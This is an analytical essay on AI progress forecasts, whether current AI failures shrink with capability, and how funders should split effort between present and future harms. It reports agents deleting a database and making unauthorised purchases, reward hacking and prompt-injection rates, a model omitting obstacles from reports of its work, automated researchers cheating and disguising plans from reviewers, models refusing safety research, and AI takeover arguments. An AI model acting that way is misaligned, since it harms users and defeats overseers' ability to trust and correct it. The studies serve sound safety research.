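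In each of five fields, Cotra also named one task that she thought AI had an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026 and a harder one with a 20% chance. She scored these predictions as of 13 August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI systems had finished a Pokémon game and solved every problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Nobody had reported an AI organising a wedding for 100 guests, and it was unclear whether one could manage a child's birthday party. She judged mathematics to be well ahead of her forecasts and logistics roughly on track. Overall, she thought AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected.

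By my reading of that list, her odds were slightly too low. By August, AI had probably done three of the five easier tasks and arguably one of the five harder ones.

Odds of 80% and 20% imply four and one, respectively, by the end of December. She also notes that she picked tasks that were easy to specify, which favours AI.

How easy a task is to check may predict the speed of progress better than whether it concerns tests or society. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt says he had expected time horizons on easy-to-check software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's suite. He now thinks they are about 20 times as long, and possibly more than 100 times. On tasks picked at random from AI companies' own work, he estimates that horizons are a half to a third as long as on METR's suite.

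Revenue does not fit that explanation, since nobody can check automatically whether a subscription was worth the money. Revenue may have grown quickly because each customer can decide alone whether to pay, whereas a hospital cannot replace its radiologists without the agreement of doctors, regulators and insurers. Both explanations came after the results were known, and there are too few cases to confirm either.

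### How the experts' dates moved

Forecasts of when AI will match people across the board moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. At the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project pushed back its dates, and its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave "around 2030" as his new estimate, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. By April his median for AI that fully automates programming had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change to unexpectedly fast progress in coding agents and their growing popularity. In November he and his colleagues all said that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. These forecasts concern different milestones, so their dates are not strictly comparable.

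Wiblin had similar trouble. In January he released an episode on why experts' dates were getting later, just as new coding agents were leading experts to move them earlier again. He calls it possibly the worst-timed thing he has ever published. By July he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, about a year sooner than before, a shift he thought was typical of people who follow the subject closely. He still saw a real possibility of a much slower path lasting until the mid-2030s.

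A broader panel gives far later dates. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate forecasting record) when AI would outperform all but the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The panel had raised its expectations of AI's impact on society by 2040 since the previous summer, so its views were moving in the same direction as the AI Futures Project's, though from a very different starting point.

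Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The panel answered before METR's study of Anthropic came out, but that study alone is unlikely to explain a gap of about 20 years. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecast dates should move closer but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half. He warns against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He also thinks many people changed their minds late, since the companies had been describing faster progress for months.

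### The forecasts nobody grades

People remember Hinton's forecast about radiologists and the 50.3% score on MATH because both forecasts were so far off. Forecasts that were about right are less memorable, and vague ones can't be proven wrong. Anthropic, for example, has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but he had to work out a more precise version before anyone could test it. He also wished Anthropic had said what it expected to happen before then.

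Even a detailed forecast can take years to grade. *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judged three of the essay's eight main predictions to be on track and one, that freely available models would fall far behind, to be clearly wrong. The other four were still open or too early to grade.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, is unusual in publicly grading all its predictions. Of the 69 it made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong, a success rate of 48%. That rate would be impressive if each prediction had a one-in-four chance of coming true, but poor if they were nearly certain.

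## Do today's failures fade as models improve, and can they be left to later AI?

Even an accurate forecast of AI progress justifies leaving today's failures alone only if progress will remove them. Some failures shrink as models become more capable. Others depend on what developers train models to do, grow as AI becomes more capable or more widely used, or come from the institutions that build and use AI. A single harm, such as Porcha Woodruff's wrongful arrest, can have several of these causes.

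### Mistakes that shrink

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants.

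On Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, the top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model got credit for a family of close variants only if it answered every variant correctly on every try. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent at 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. All five could solve every family when one success in several attempts was enough, so they mostly had the skills but didn't apply them consistently.

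More capable models did much better on this stricter measure. Among the 12 models that Kelly and colleagues compared in detail, the weakest passed only 18.6% of the families. The exam also gives a rough idea of how fast models are improving. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries in May or June 2026, and by November the best models were getting nearly all of these questions right. Some of that gain isn't real improvement, though. One of the five was a small, cheap model, so the best systems may never have found some of the questions hard, and a model that gets a question wrong once by bad luck will usually do better next time without having improved. Choosing questions that models had failed also makes the exam a poor guide to how often they fail at easy tasks in general.

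Mistakes about images made up 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped far less with images than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of vision, found that accuracy at counting stayed between 4.6% and 27.5% even as overall scores rose. General capability can therefore improve for years while one of the skills behind it barely improves.

### Agents that succeed only sometimes

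Mistakes can do more harm when an AI system can act. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator bought something without the user's confirmation. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, recount both cases and ask whether agents are becoming more dependable as well as more accurate.

Researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks, such as searching the web and handling files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks. Each model tried every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made the agents' tools fail at random. Over the 24 months, overall reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely at all on the assistant tasks, while accuracy rose much faster.

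Their measure of consistent outcomes is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of tries at a task that succeed. A system that always succeeds gets 1, and so does one that always fails, because the user knows what to expect from either.

| Success rate on a task | Consistency |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 98% | 0.92 |

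An agent whose success rate on a task rises from 10% to 50% therefore becomes less consistent, and becomes more consistent only as it improves further. This may partly explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, although Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a problem. Two years of small gains also cannot show that inconsistency is permanent, since an agent that always succeeded would be perfectly consistent. But people are already using agents for many tasks on which success rates are still in the middle range, where consistency is lowest.

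The parts of the overall score also followed different trends. Recent models were noticeably better at stating how confident they should be and less likely to break rules, for example by changing a booking without authorisation. But they had improved little at giving the same result twice or telling which of their answers were wrong. Rabanser and colleagues think developers probably worked on the first two problems deliberately.

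The study covers only two sets of tasks and predates the models of autumn 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan, who both worked on it, also wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, and the results fit their view that useful AI will spread slowly. Others can repeat the measurements, so this is no reason to doubt them, but different metrics could make progress look faster. Better reliability may not reduce the harm if people stop checking the agents' work as errors become rarer.

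### Failures that depend on training

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses 6,000 questions on subjects from law to software to measure how often models make up an answer instead of admitting they don't know. Its guessing rate, which it calls the hallucination rate, is the percentage of wrong answers among all the questions a model either got wrong or declined to answer.

In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered the most questions correctly (53%), according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. But its guessing rate was 88%, the same as for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. This means it gave wrong answers to about 41 of every 100 questions (88% of the 47 it did not get right). With the same number of correct answers and a guessing rate of 4%, it would have given about two wrong answers.

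Artificial Analysis (2025) blames the usual way of grading models for encouraging them to guess. If a right answer scores one point and a wrong answer scores zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Developers who train for such tests will get models that guess. The company's own index subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

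A year later, leading models differed enormously. The table combines the company's results from September to November 2026.

| Model | Developer | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

General capability does not explain these differences. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, which was only modestly more accurate on these questions than its predecessor. The rate then rose to 59% with the more capable GPT-6.2 Astra. Google cut its rate from 88% to 4% in about a year, which shows how fast a failure can shrink when a developer works on it. The fall followed the release of a test that penalises guessing, but the timing alone doesn't show that the test caused it. A model can also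 lower its guessing rate by declining questions it would have answered correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon, not Argon, ranks first on the Artificial Analysis index, which counts both right and wrong answers.

Reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in how a task is checked instead of doing the task, follows a similar pattern. The security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of such behaviour on 1 December. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 did so 4.1% of the time, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan says models often learn the habit in training, when passing a check earns a reward whether or not they did the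 work. Even at a rate of 4.1%, an agent that meets 50 such opportunities a day would cheat about twice a day.

The ranking changes on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or document an AI system reads. Google's newest models did best. Attackers with 15 tries succeeded 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon, but 94.3% of the time against an open model from Nvidia. Gray Swan, which developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, also sells private testing to AI companies. It says it pays for the public tests itself and controls what it publishes. Nvidia's poor result at least suggests that the partnership did not protect it.

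A newer model can also be worse than the one it replaces. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found it more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing its own work. It was also less resistant to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, and OpenAI adjusted the model in response. So how soon this kind of failure ends depends largely on what developers, their customers and regulators demand, which the capability trend does not show.

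### Harms that grow

Better AI makes some harms worse because it helps the people who cause them. The UK government's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. A typical Astra run took 15 hours and cost $168. The institute tested the models without the guardrails the public versions have, so an ordinary customer could not simply repeat the attack.

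The UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result "a significant step up in cyber-capability" and warned that some UK businesses' networks could be at risk. It advised organisations to take old systems offline and to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated. Peter Haigh, one of its senior technologists, said the advice was not new but the urgency was. Engadget also reports that an AI-powered hack has already taken down some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions for days, though one case cannot show how fast such attacks are increasing.

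Defenders get better AI too, and may eventually gain more from it than attackers. But a hospital that waits for that is exposed in the meantime, and it can retire its old systems now without better AI.

Wider use can increase a harm even if each model makes fewer mistakes. Roughly,

total harm = number of uses × failure rate × damage per failure

If the failure rate falls from 4% to 1% while use grows tenfold, the total harm is two and a half times as large. Benchmarks measure only the failure rate. Each failure can also do more damage if people trust better systems with bank accounts and medical records that they would have kept from weaker ones.

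### Harms that lie in institutions

The Kenyan moderators who labelled violent text for ChatGPT were poorly paid and inadequately protected. A more capable model will not raise their wages. It might do the labelling itself, which would spare people the trauma but also take away their income, and the company would still have to decide whether to compensate those it had already harmed. Similarly, if a developer trained a model on someone's photographs or writing without permission, making the model more accurate does not supply that permission.

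Institutions also decide who gets the improvements. Capability trends describe the best models, but many people encounter AI through a cheap or outdated model chosen by an employer, a bank or a government office. An old system can still wrongly refuse someone a loan after better ones are available. The choice of model can matter more than a year of progress at the frontier, since the weakest models in Gray Swan's and Google's tests failed many times as often as the best.

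### Can test scores tell the kinds apart?

One way to find out which failures will shrink is to check whether more capable models also do better on safety tests. *Safetywashing* (2024) checked this across many safety benchmarks and dozens of models, and found that many scores correlated strongly with general capability and with the computing power used in training. The title refers to presenting an ordinary gain in capability as an advance in safety. The paper recommended that safety researchers concentrate on goals that general progress does not already achieve.

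Even if a safety score has always risen with capability, the correlation cannot establish that present failures will fade without anyone working on them, because newer models have usually had more safety training as well as more computing power. If every developer doubled its safety staff whenever it doubled its computing power, safety scores would rise with computing power even if the staff's work caused all of the improvement. The correlation would then stop predicting safety scores once developers relied on it and cut the staff.

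The models of 2024 are also far behind today's. In a more recent example, from late 2026, general capability did not predict how often models guessed, at least among the leading ones. A fairer test would be to train two versions of the same model, one with work on a particular failure and one without, and compare them at increasing model sizes.

### Handing the repairs to AI

Another reason to wait is that even if failures do not disappear by themselves, future AI systems might find remedies much more cheaply than people can. The best evidence so far comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten failures in small open models. Several of these failures are present harms, including social bias, privacy violations, made-up claims and sycophancy (agreeing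 with users who are wrong).

Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training the model, and saw its scores on three to five benchmarks before trying again. They also shared their results. For each benchmark, the score was

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

so a model that improves from 40% to 70% closes half of the gap to a perfect 100%. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no gain. An agent therefore could not succeed by doing well on one test and ignoring the rest. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, and kept one safety test hidden from the agents.

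The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures, also did better on the hidden test, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The size of the reductions is less impressive. In two runs on sycophancy with the full set-up, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average, and cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. Still, the advantage is real, because a laboratory could use the same cheap trial and error.

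A further experiment came closer to what a company would need. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had missed most of Anthropic's usual safety training. The early version then scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. Earlier work had transferred less well. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes a study of how a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. The study's AI agents far outperformed human researchers on small models, but their best method did not significantly improve a Claude model that Anthropic sells, according to gentic.news' *Anthropic's Autonomous AI Researchers Ace Lab Test, Fail Production Transfer* (2026).

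Chen and colleagues confirmed that the automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, and a few tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the reported methods came from cheating, but the agents were not trying hard to hide it, and one that tried harder might escape notice.

The agents could make progress because other people had already built tests for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues say the approach is weak where a failure has no test, because the agents would have no measure to improve. Problems that appear only after days of work would also be slower to fix, because each trial would take days. They worry that safety could then improve more slowly than capability. So even if a harm is left to later AI, someone must first define and measure it. For social bias, researchers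 concerned with present harms did much of that work.

### Choosing what to repair

When no test exists, a researcher has to judge which ideas are worth trying. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced safety researchers to rate research proposals, then checked whether AI models preferred the same ones. The researchers often disagreed, so Baig and colleagues had them discuss their ratings in pairs and kept only confident judgements in which one proposal scored at least two points higher out of five. This left 92 pairs of proposals. They estimate that another human researcher would pick the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, where chance is 50%.

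With only 92 pairs, chance typically moves a score by about five percentage points, so 60% is weak evidence that even Fable 5 had any skill at the task. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to 50%, although they were among the best models on general tests of agents. Almost every model scored within the range that guessing could easily produce, so the test is weak evidence that this kind of judgement improves with general ability. Baig and colleagues still think future models could close the gap, because Fable 5 reached 69% on the pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

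The result has weaknesses. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models in *TASTE* had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Agreement with experts is also an imperfect measure because the experts may be wrong. *IdeaTaste* (2026) avoids part of that problem by comparing AI proposals with papers that researchers later published. Reviewers who did not know which were which rated the AI proposals almost as well presented but much less likely to succeed.

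AI does far better when benchmarks show which idea was right, as they did for the agents that Chen and colleagues tested. So AI may soon be excellent at finding a remedy once someone has specified the problem and how to measure success, while remaining a poor judge of which problems deserve attention. A funder that planned to leave present harms until later would most want to delegate those judgements.

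AI systems must also be willing to do the work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would deliberately sabotage safety research, and confirmed no cases. But two of the models, both Claude models from 2025, frequently refused to help with it. Open refusal is much easier to deal with than sabotage, though it still delays the work.

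### The price of waiting

Suppose a present harm costs its victims 10 a year, in millions of dollars or any other unit. A remedy available now costs 15 and removes 80% of the harm. At some later date, better AI will provide a remedy that is nearly free. Acting now prevents 8 a year until that date, so it is worth the money if

8 × years until the later remedy > 15

which means a wait of more than about 1.9 years.

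Nobody knows when the later remedy will arrive, so suppose there is a 70% chance it takes one year and a 30% chance it takes six.

| Years until the later remedy | Chance | Harm prevented by acting now | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 8 | −7 |
| 6 | 30% | 48 | 33 |
| 2.5 (average) | | 20 | 5 |

Acting now wastes 7 in the most likely case, but it gains 5 on average because the six-year wait is so much worse than the short one. Someone who planned only for the most likely date would wrongly choose to wait. With these numbers, acting now is better whenever the chance of the six-year wait is above 17.5%.

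A third option is to wait a year and buy the present remedy only if the later one has not arrived. This gains nothing in the 70% case. In the 30% case, it prevents 40 of harm over the remaining five years at a cost of 15, a gain of 25, so the average gain is 7.5. That is better than acting now, as long as victims can recover from the first year's harm and the present remedy is still available at the same price. Waiting remains the better plan whenever the chance that the later remedy arrives within a year is above 53%, because the expected saving on the present remedy (15 times that chance) then exceeds the 8 of harm suffered in the first year.

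The later remedy also has to reach people. If AI systems can solve the problem in one year but hospitals or police forces need another year to adopt the solution, the harm lasts for two years, which is past the break-even point of 1.9 years, so acting now is better. Growing use also favors acting now. If the harm doubles from one year to the next, acting now prevents 8 in the first year and 16 in the second, and the break-even point falls to about 1.4 years. Harms that lie in an institution, such as the treatment of data workers, may never have a technical remedy.

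These sums count a dollar of harm as equal to a dollar of spending, although different people usually bear them. The company that saves 15 by waiting rarely bears the loss of 10 a year. It also has little reason to check after a year whether the promised remedy has arrived, so the third option needs someone with the duty and the money to check. When Joy Buolamwini assumed that somebody else would fix the face-detection software, nobody was responsible for checking.

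## When does a forecast justify moving effort to future harms?

A forecast of AI progress gives the chance that some dangerous capability arrives by a given date, which is often the least important factor in deciding whether to move money or staff. A funder also needs to know how large the harm would be, how much of it a unit of work would avert, how many people already work on preventing it, how long the work takes, and whether the harm is reversible.

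### A threshold for moving

Suppose that one unit of effort, such as a researcher's year, averts 10 units of present harm. The same effort spent on a future harm averts 200 if the dangerous capability arrives soon and only 5 if it doesn't, because with more time other people would probably have done the work anyway. If p is the chance of early arrival, work on the future harm averts more on average when

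200p + 5(1 − p) > 10

which is true whenever p is above about 2.6%. A funder needs very little confidence in the trend to pass that threshold.

Work on the future harm might be only a tenth as effective, for example because nobody knows how to defend against a system that does not exist yet. A unit of this work would then avert either 20 or 0.5, and the threshold would rise to about 49%. The table shows the average harm averted by a unit of future work, compared with 10 for a unit of present work.

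| Chance of early arrival | Work as effective as hoped | A tenth as effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 0.7 |
| 10% | 24.5 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 63.5 | 6.4 |
| 60% | 122 | 12.2 |

Two forecasters who disagree about how fast time horizons double might put the chance of early arrival at 10% and 30%. With these figures, both should fund the work if it is as effective as hoped, and neither should if it is a tenth as effective. Their disagreement doesn't change the decision in either case, so they would do better to argue about what the work can achieve.

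A funder who can't tell which column is right should average them. If the two are equally likely, the threshold is about 7%, which is much closer to the good case's 2.6% than to the bad case's 49% because the good case is so much better.

### Work that comes too late

The figure of 200 assumes that the work is ready when the capability arrives, because work that is late has no value. If a steeper trend moves the forecast date earlier, the capability is more likely to arrive within ten years, but slow work is also more likely to be late.

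| | Old forecast | New forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival within 3 years | 10% | 40% |
| Arrival in 3 to 10 years | 40% | 30% |
| Later arrival | 50% | 30% |
| Harm averted by work that is ready at once | 102.5 | 141.5 |
| Harm averted by work that takes 3 years | 82.5 | 61.5 |

A new forecast that AI will arrive sooner than expected makes quick work on future harms more valuable and slow work on the same harms less valuable. It is therefore a reason to move effort from the slow work to the quick work.

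The loss from finishing work too late can still be fairly small. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord considers whether to write another book about the dangers of AI. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and influence anyone. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He defines transformative AI roughly as AI that could take over the world if its aims were bad and that doubles the pace of science and technology. His median date is 2038, but his 80% range runs from three to a hundred years away.

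With a range that wide, planning for a single date is a mistake, even if it is the most likely date. Ord splits Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term. In that forecast, AI has a 28% chance of first matching top human experts at virtually all mental work during the current term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% during all later terms. A plan that suits only the most likely term would therefore have a 65% chance of being wrong.

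Whether people can repair the harm also matters. Suppose the 200 consists of 20 a year for ten years. If society could end the harm a year after it began, preparing in advance would avert only the first year's 20, and the threshold would rise from 2.6% to 33%. Extinction is the extreme case of irreparable harm, which is a reason to prepare for it early whatever the slope of the trend. But some present harms are irreparable too. Nobody can give back the months a wrongly convicted person spent in prison, so the 10 for present harms has to include such losses in full.

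### Why the answer is usually a split

In the example so far, every unit of effort is equally useful, so a funder who passes the threshold should move everything to future harms. In practice, the first researchers to work on a problem usually achieve more than the thousandth, because they get the most promising projects.

Suppose 100 units of effort are split evenly between present and future harms, and that doubling the effort on either side halves the value of the next unit there. With a 10% chance of early arrival, the next unit at the even split would avert 10 units of harm if spent on present harms and 24.5 if spent on future ones. The best division makes the next unit equally valuable on both sides, with 71 units going to future harms and 29 to present ones. If a new forecast tripled the chance of early arrival to 30%, the future share would rise only to 86. If the chance stayed at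 10% but future work were a tenth as effective, the future share would be 20.

The rate of diminishing returns is also a guess. If doubling the effort cut the value of the next unit by about 30% instead of half, the share for future harms at a 10% chance would rise from 71% to 86%.

All this applies to a whole field, or to a government that funds much of one. A donor with one unit out of the 100 hardly changes the value of the next unit on either side, and does the most good by giving it all to the side that other people have underfunded. The best allocation therefore depends on who is making it. Ord wants governments, universities and civil society to do more to prepare for early arrival, but he suspects that people who already work on AI risk neglect projects that need five years or more to produce results. In Wiblin's summary of an August 2026 interview, Ord accepts that work aimed at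 early arrival has the advantage of being more concrete and more neglected, but he still favours a balanced portfolio.

### Starting too early

Work against a future threat can also come too soon. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked when people should do different kinds of work against existential risks, meaning threats of human extinction or something comparably final. His first consideration, which he calls nearsightedness, is that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take or what would help. A decade of work on making self-improving AI safer might be worth more if done later, because someone who does it now could then discover that another danger mattered more, that work on regulation would have achieved more, or that ordinary AI research would have solved the problem anyway.

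Other considerations favour starting early. Correcting the course of a field that is heading in the wrong direction does more good the sooner it happens. Training, better organisation and political influence are worth more when gained early because there are more years to use them. Recruiting people who go on to recruit others can grow exponentially for a while, and Ord thought that an early hour spent this way could well produce a hundred hours of work later. He added that growing too fast might change a movement's values or make it collapse. Some research also has stages that must be done in order, but he was least sure about this point because the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most.

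Ord found it quite plausible that research on a specific risk was worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later, and that work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much in 2014 as later. He offered no data for either figure. In the example, a tenfold discount raised the threshold from 2.6% to 49%, but a tenfold premium would remove it, because the work would avert 50 even if the capability arrived late. The same forecast can therefore justify moving effort to one project but not to another aimed at the same future harm.

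The example also shows roughly how much it is worth to learn which choice is better. Suppose a funder with 100 units puts the chance of early arrival at 10% and thinks work on future harms is equally likely to be fully effective or a tenth as effective. Ignoring diminishing returns, the best plan without more evidence is to spend everything on future harms, which averts about 13.5 per unit on average. If a study could first settle how effective that work would be, the funder would choose future harms half the time (averting 24.5) and present harms the other half (averting 10), for an average of about 17.3. Such a study would be worth up to 22 of the 100 units. Real studies seldom settle a question completely, but even a partial answer could be worth a good deal.

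Ord's practical advice depended on a forecast. He cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, and inferred that most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years away. He therefore suggested spending the next decade mainly on direction, skills and growth, and leaving most research on specific risks until afterwards. That decade has passed, and his current median is about 12 years away, so his reasoning now supports more direct work. Researchers also understand the threat better. In 2014 nobody had invented the transformer, and a safety technique designed for the AI of that time might have been irrelevant to today's language models.

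Even then, he made exceptions for some early research on specific risks, which was necessary to find out whether the risks were real and to win enough academic respect to attract other researchers. His essay does not discuss present harms, but it suggests that a funder could help people whom AI is hurting now with money that it is too early to spend on future harms, then redirect the funding when the danger is easier to see. Staff are harder to move, because an expert on discrimination in lending cannot become an expert on AI control in a few weeks.

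### Where does the probability come from?

All these calculations need a value for p. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a good way to estimate p for extinction caused by AI. Insurers estimate the chance of a car accident from the records of similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact, though nobody has ever observed one, because thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls with size. Extinction caused by AI has no comparable past events and no reliable theory, so estimates of its probability rest on personal judgement.

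Personal judgements of the extinction risk from AI vary widely. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a Forecasting Research Institute tournament from late 2022 the best exercise of its kind. After participants had spent months trying to persuade each other, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave at least 12%, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure indistinguishable from zero on the published graph. The estimates of these two quarters differed by a factor of at least 100.

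Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record is a poor guide to whether to trust their estimates of rare risks, because exaggeration of those risks is undetectable in practice. In their thought experiment, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event. The other also knows them but never gives a figure below 1%, and so greatly overstates the rarest risks. If the two forecast different events of all kinds, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better one had the higher score, even with a scoring rule that heavily penalizes overconfidence.

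That number is high partly because of the test's design. If both forecasters answered the same questions, all about events with a true chance below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough. An organisation willing to wait could therefore find out who exaggerates the risk of ordinary rare events, but it still could not be sure that the same person exaggerates the risk of extinction, which resembles none of the test questions.

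Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments basing policy on these forecasts, but not to companies and other private decision makers using them. They object particularly to policy that burdens some people more than others, such as restricting AI models that anyone can download. They argue that a state that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they could not reasonably reject, and that a guess is not such a reason. This argument is strong against a ban that rests on someone's estimate of 10%, but much weaker against a foundation using a forecast to choose between two grants, because the foundation coerces nobody and has to choose something.

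With the figures in the example, a funder who spends everything on present harms is acting as if p were below 2.6%, even if they never name a probability. The AI Futures Project similarly accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of assuming that people who are uncertain enough about a danger should behave as if they were sure of being safe.

### Speculative risks and familiar ones

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if research might show it to be zero. Their example is the asteroid YR4. Early in 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor do not count nuclear war as speculative, because further observation is unlikely to show whether it will happen.

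The AI Futures Project replies that forecasts of nuclear war are hardly better founded. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter at 40% or more. Two teams of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold over the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. So disagreement about the numbers can't be what separates speculative risks from others. Astronomers responded to the asteroid by taking more measurements, because that was a cheap way to settle the question. If AI takeover is speculative in the same sense, the example supports paying for research that could show whether the danger is real before paying for expensive remedies.

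Narayanan and Kapoor have since written that governments spend far too little on protection against catastrophes, and that well-understood causal paths are enough to show this. They cite a 2019 report, convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, which estimated that adequate pandemic preparation would cost $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. They also worry about cyberattacks that spread from one system to another. They think AI makes such dangers worse, and that the sensible response is to address the dangers themselves.

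An essay in Breakthrough Journal (2026) similarly objects to using extinction as the test of whether a danger deserves attention. It discusses a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, of how AI might cause extinction. RAND ruled out nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads to kill everyone, although there are enough to kill hundreds of millions or more. A funder who considered only extinction risks would therefore have to exclude nuclear war.

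It makes practical sense to prefer familiar paths, because when people understand how a harm comes about, they can estimate how much a given measure would reduce it. In the example, that estimate mattered more than the date. But the preference also directs money to the harms that most resemble past ones, and a new technology may cause harms unlike them.

### When the case for the harm is weak

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026) examines one path to catastrophe, in which AI systems take control from humanity because power is useful for almost any goal. The paper separates three claims that people tend to run together: that power would help AI agents achieve many different goals, that many agents would therefore seek power, and that they would seek so much of it that humanity permanently lost control. Money would help most people with most of their goals, but few would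 rob a bank even if they were certain to get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Anyone arguing for the third claim has to show that AI agents would lack any such restraint.

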